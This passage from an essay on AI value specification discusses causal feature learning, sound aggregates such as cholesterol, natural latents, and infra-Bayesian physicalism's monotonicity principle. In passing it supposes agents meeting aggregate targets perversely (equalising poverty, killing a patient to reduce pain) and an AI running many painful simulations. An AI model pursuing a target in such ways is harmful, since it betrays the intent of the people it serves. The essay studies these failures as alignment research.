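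Standard clustering, which groups temperature maps by appearance alone, never identified El Niño and La Niña more precisely than causal feature learning did, even with up to 16 groups. A toy example shows why the methods differ. Suppose $x$ and $y$ each fall into two separate ranges but have no influence on each other. Clustering finds four clumps of data, while causal feature learning finds a single class, because the value of $x$ makes no difference to $y$. In another check, Chalupka and colleagues shuffled the weeks so that the winds no longer matched the temperatures. No group then contained a large share of El Niño or La Niña weeks.

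People chose the program's region and number of groups, and supplied the assumption that winds cause temperatures. With only two or three groups, El Niño did not stand out. Sea temperatures also influence the winds, and the theorems that connect observational classes with causal ones do not cover feedback. The study is good evidence that a program can find a valuable variable without first finding objects, but weaker evidence that the variable is causal.

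For an agent's values, the main limitation is that the classes depend on the chosen effect. Two wind maps with the same effect on the sea may have different effects on sailors. The method also merges conditions that differ only in something people value for its own sake. If nobody can tell the grandmother's ring from its copy, the two have the same effects and belong to one class. Causal feature learning can therefore help an agent learn what influences the things it values, but somebody must first include those things in $y$.

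### Telling an agent to change an aggregate

Doctors measure total cholesterol, which combines LDL ("bad cholesterol") and HDL ("good cholesterol"). The two have different effects on heart disease, so total cholesterol has no single effect on it. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines analysed this kind of ambiguity in 2004, and Chalupka and colleagues use cholesterol to illustrate it.

Suppose the risk of heart disease follows an invented formula, $L - 2H$, where $L$ is the LDL level and $H$ is the HDL level. A patient with $L = 130$ and $H = 50$ has a total of 180 and a risk score of 30. An agent is told to lower the total to 160.

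| What the agent does | $L$ | $H$ | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers LDL | 110 | 50 | 160 | 10 |
| Lowers HDL | 130 | 30 | 160 | 70 |

Both actions carry out the instruction, but one more than doubles the patient's risk score. The question "What happens if total cholesterol is 160?" has no answer until someone specifies how the total gets there. Past records do not supply an answer, because they reflect whatever mixture of causes changed people's cholesterol. If diet had mostly lowered LDL, a low total would have been associated with healthy hearts, and an agent that learned from those records might choose a drug that lowers HDL.

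The same ambiguity affects many of the aggregates that people care about. An agent can keep the average temperature of a room at 20 degrees by keeping one half at 0 and the other at 40. It can bring the Gini index to zero by making everyone equally poor, or reduce total pain by killing the patient. The ambiguity is harmless if the aggregate is all that matters. But people usually name an aggregate because it normally accompanies something else they want, and that connection may fail when an agent changes the aggregate in an unusual way.

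The definition of causal classes gives a condition for avoiding the problem. An aggregate $A$ is sound for an outcome $y$ if all the detailed conditions with the same value of $A$ have the same effect:

$$A(x_1) = A(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; P(y \mid man(x_1)) = P(y \mid man(x_2))$$

Total cholesterol fails this condition, because it would satisfy it only if a unit of LDL and a unit of HDL had the same effect on risk. In the invented example, $L - 2H$ satisfies it because the risk depends on nothing else. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container also satisfies it well, since the gas settles at the same pressure whether a flame or a stirrer warmed it to that temperature.

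The condition is very demanding if it must hold exactly. Chalupka and colleagues note that almost no probability distributions allow any real grouping of detailed conditions, so scientists who use macro-variables must be assuming that the condition holds at least approximately. An aggregate can also be sound for one outcome, such as heart disease, but not for another, such as strokes, so an agent that cares about both needs classes fine enough for both. The classes shrink as the number of outcomes grows, and an agent that cared about everything might have no sound aggregates left.

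### Testing natural latents on temperature, trust and fairness

Wentworth and Lorell define natural latents by how information is spread over different parts of the world, so nobody has to choose an outcome. A latent variable is natural over two parts if the parts are independent given the latent (mediation) and either part is enough to recover it (redundancy). The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because once you know the bias, knowing one roll doesn't help you predict the next. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph, since almost any patch shows it.

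Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. If two agents with different ontologies each find one, they have found the same variable, whatever they call it. Redundancy alone is enough for a value to carry over to any model that fully explains how the parts are connected.

Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in the approximate version of the theorem in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same again. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

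**Temperature** is redundant across chunks of air in a room if the chunks are large enough, but not across single molecules. A cube of air a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 25 million molecules. Treating air as a simple gas, an estimate of the temperature from their speeds is typically off by about 0.05 degrees, while an estimate from one molecule would be off by more than 200 degrees. Temperature also stops being redundant if there is a heater at one end of the room, because the average for the whole room can't then be estimated from the cold end alone.

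Trust can pass too, if people act on it often enough. Suppose Ann is equally likely to trust Ben or not. Whenever she has a chance to confide in him, she does so with probability 0.8 if she trusts him and 0.2 if she doesn't, independently of other occasions. Let $X_1$ be her conduct in spring and $X_2$ her conduct in autumn. With one occasion in each season, knowing her conduct in either season reduces the uncertainty about her trust from one bit to 0.72 bits. With twenty occasions in each season, it reduces the uncertainty to about 0.006 bits. Any model that explains why her spring and autumn conduct match must then determine her trust almost completely.

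The variable that passes this test may not quite be trust. Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them, and Ann might confide in Ben only because he has a poor memory. She would act the same way if she trusted him, so an observer can infer from her conduct only that she relies on him. If Ann and Ben live on different continents and never speak, their trust may not show in their conduct at all. Looking inside Ann's head would help, but the test would then need two parts of her brain that each reveal whom she trusts, and nobody knows whether such parts exist.

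**Fairness** among a few people can't be inferred from a single part if each part is one person's holding. Ben has 10 units in both the equal world (10, 10, 10) and the unequal world (2, 10, 18), so his holding does not reveal which world he lives in. The Gini index of a large country, however, can be estimated from a sample. Two random samples of 10,000 households give nearly the same index, so any model that explains why the samples resemble each other must contain that index, at least approximately. But both samples will probably miss the one village where a family has lost everything, and neither records whether somebody had the power to decide whom the others could marry.

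Redundancy therefore favours facts that can be learned from many parts of the world. A promise made in front of a hundred wedding guests is redundant, because any half of the guests can report it. A promise to a dying friend that nobody else heard is not redundant, but few people would think it less binding. If people care about things that leave few traces, an agent can still represent those things, but they are not guaranteed to survive a change of model.

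### Values about what the universe computes

A different approach is to define values on something that stays the same in every physical theory. In his 2009 work on updateless decision theory, Wei Dai suggested that an agent's preferences could be about the execution histories of programs, meaning the step-by-step records of what the programs do. A program's execution history does not depend on whether physicists believe in atoms or quantum fields.

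Kosoy and Appel (2021) develop a mathematical theory of this general kind in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They first consider a remedy like de Blanc's, in which each physical theory comes with a map from its states to the ontology that defines the agent's values. They reject it because it makes strange hypotheses too easy to state.

In the podcast interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy illustrates the underlying worry with an AI system that describes the world only through its own camera images and prefers simple hypotheses. If somebody throws a towel over the camera, the system gives serious weight to the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black, because that hypothesis takes only slightly longer to state than ordinary physics. A physicist would dismiss it, because a camera is a complicated thing with no special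 place in the laws of nature. Kosoy and Appel argue that a built-in map from physics to paperclips would cause the same trouble, by making it easy to state the hypothesis that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red.

Their alternative is that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the physical states themselves. This requires an account of when the universe carries out a computation. Marcus Ogren gives a fairly accessible one in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which presents mathematics by Kosoy. It has three ingredients:

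- $\gamma$ is a complete list of answers to questions of the form "what does this program output?" Most possible lists contain mistakes.
- $\phi$ is a possible physical universe, with its whole history.
- $\alpha$ is the set of lists that are compatible with what happens in that universe.

If every list in $\alpha$ gives 63 as the answer to 7 × 9, then something physical depends on the answer, and the universe has run the computation. For example, somebody may have used a working calculator, or laid out 63 tiles in seven rows of nine. If some lists give 63 and others give 42, nothing that happens depends on the answer, so the universe has not run the computation.

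An agent starts with beliefs about $\gamma$ and $\phi$ together. An operation called the bridge transform turns these into beliefs about $\alpha$. The agent's loss function, which assigns higher numbers to worse outcomes, takes $(\gamma, \alpha)$ as its input. Because the physical universe $\phi$ is not an input, a new physics cannot leave the loss undefined. Agents with different bodies and sensors can also have the same loss function, which Ogren counts as an advantage for defining what it means for an AI system to share a person's goals.

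Objects play no special role here either. To specify a diamond maximiser, a designer chooses a theory of physics in which diamond is well defined and writes a program that simulates it. Diamond then counts as real if the universe runs the part of the simulation that contains it. A chemical and a quantum-mechanical definition of diamond might agree in our universe and differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel treat the choice between them as a matter of definition. They suggest that human values are not very different, because most of what people value concerns people and social interactions, and the brain implicitly contains a theory of these.

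A program that simulates people could represent a promise, a friendship or a fair division as easily as a diamond. But somebody would have to write the program, or an AI system would have to extract it from human brains. Either way, the pointers problem remains, because someone must still determine which program corresponds to "trust". The theory guarantees that such a value can be represented in every physical ontology, but does not identify the value.

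The format also implies a position on copies of minds, because $\alpha$ records which computations have run but not how many times. If two brains in exactly the same state are in agony, $\alpha$ has the same value for that computation as it would for one such brain. This corresponds to Bostrom's Unification, the view that an exact copy adds no further experience. A designer could avoid this result by valuing a larger computation that simulates a world containing both brains, but the extra suffering would then depend on that larger program.

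Whether a computation has run may also seem to depend on what the agent believes. If the agent's hypothesis includes a mathematical fact, the bridge transform always treats that fact as physically present. Kosoy and Appel worry that this makes reality subjective, but point out that an agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned a fact, there is a physical trace of it. Ogren applies this to simulated minds, arguing that you can conclude somebody would find an experience unpleasant without running the full computation, but you can't know exactly how she would respond unless the computation runs somewhere. An AI system that predicted her pain in full detail would therefore produce that pain.

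### Why the theory could not express a dislike of suffering

With Kosoy and Appel's original bridge transform, an agent can establish that the universe runs a computation, but never that it doesn't. However well the agent knows the world, a closer look might reveal tiny features that depend on some further computation. The agent is also infra-Bayesian, so unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, it works with a set of probability distributions and judges each action by the worst expected result in the set.

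These two features together have a surprising effect. Let $J$ be a program that produces a joyful experience and $P$ a program that produces a painful one. One agent's loss is 0 if $J$ runs and 1 if it does not. Another agent's loss is 1 if $P$ runs and 0 if it does not. The table shows how each agent scores its plans.

| Agent's goal | Score if the plan ensures that the program runs | Score if the plan does not run it |
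|---|---|---|
| $J$ should run | 0 | 1 |
| $P$ should not run | 1 | 1 |

The agent that wants joy has a reason to run $J$, but the agent that wants to prevent pain can never rule out that $P$ is running somewhere. Its worst case is therefore 1 whatever it does, so it is indifferent between causing the pain and preventing it.

Kosoy and Appel conclude that the loss function might as well satisfy what they call the monotonicity principle. A smaller set $\alpha$ means that physical events settle the answers to more questions, so more computations have run. The principle requires that

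$$\alpha' \subseteq \alpha \;\Rightarrow\; L(\gamma, \alpha') \le L(\gamma, \alpha)$$

In other words, running additional computations can never make things worse, if the programs' outputs stay the same.

An agent that obeys the principle can still help someone in pain. Suppose the loss is 10 if no computation of Ann's mind runs, 9 if the only one that runs is of Ann in agony, and 0 if the only one that runs is of Ann in good health. The agent will cure Ann rather than leave her in pain, but it will also prefer a life of agony for her to her never having existed. If one copy of Ann is healthy and another is in agony, the principle requires a loss no higher than 0, so the second copy's agony doesn't increase the loss. In Kosoy and Appel's construction for a selfish agent with several copies, the loss is that of the best-off copy.

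The principle thus rules out minimising suffering as a goal in its own right. An agent can reduce suffering only by replacing it with something better. Kosoy and Appel call this odd, because people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They consider four possibilities. People may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution gave them no reason to be. The formalism may be flawed. People who prefer death to torture may in effect assign some probability to an afterlife, since nobody can be certain what follows death. Or perhaps everyone should accept the principle, even if it seems strange.

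The appeal to an afterlife is the least convincing of these. Someone can be as sure as anyone ever is that death ends all experience and still prefer death to endless torture. Such a person does not seem to be betting on an afterlife. People may have this preference because they are not perfect physicalists, but that gives a designer no way to build it into a physicalist agent.

Kosoy and Appel imagine an AI system that learns its user's values and then applies them in the restricted form the principle requires. They expect the results to be close to what the user wants in all probable scenarios. The system might choose badly between the destruction of everything and a future worse than destruction, but then something has probably gone terribly wrong already. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad, though they see little incentive for that. People who care most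 about preventing extreme suffering will find this less reassuring, because the exceptions are the outcomes they fear most. Even without creating separate worlds, an AI system might have an incentive to run many painful computations, because it could predict people by simulating them in detail. A loss function that obeys the principle would not penalize those computations.

### Removing the monotonicity principle

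Ogren presents a conservative bridge transform to replace the original, which Ogren calls liberal. The liberal transform keeps every possibility consistent with the agent's beliefs, including the possibility that the universe runs every computation. The conservative transform starts only from possibilities in which the universe runs no more computations than those beliefs require, so an agent can conclude that a program is not running. In the table, the score for a plan that does not run $P$ can then fall from 1 to 0, which gives the agent a reason to prevent the pain. Selfish agents with several copies can also have goals that depend on more than the best-off copy.

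Kosoy and Appel had already considered something similar in 2021 and described it as an easy way out. They objected that it spoils a property called refinement, under which an agent that narrows its beliefs should also narrow its conclusions about what the universe computes. They expected losing this property to interfere with learning.

Ogren acknowledges the loss with an example that has only one possible physical universe and one program, which outputs either 1 or 2. An agent that considers both outputs possible concludes, by the conservative transform, that the universe is not running the program. If the agent believes that the output is 1, it concludes that the universe is running the program. The second belief is narrower than the first, but it leads to a conclusion the first excluded.

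The two transforms therefore fail in opposite ways for an agent that wants to prevent suffering. With the liberal transform, the agent can never be confident that a painful computation is not running. With the conservative one, an agent that has no idea how physics and computation are connected is confident that they are not connected. If it knew nothing about whether a machine could feel pain, it might conclude that the machine feels none. The conservative transform would work better for an agent with definite hypotheses about how brains and computers work, since it would find the computations those hypotheses require.

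Ogren proves that the new transform keeps other useful properties. For example, applying it to its own output changes nothing. It also applies to every belief about computations that meets two basic conditions, one of which is that an agent cannot be confident of a program's result unless the universe runs the program. But Ogren says the theory still lacks a connection to learning, and leaves for future work a proof that such an agent would do nearly as well as one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. Without that proof, it is unclear whether the missing property does the damage that Kosoy and Appel expected.
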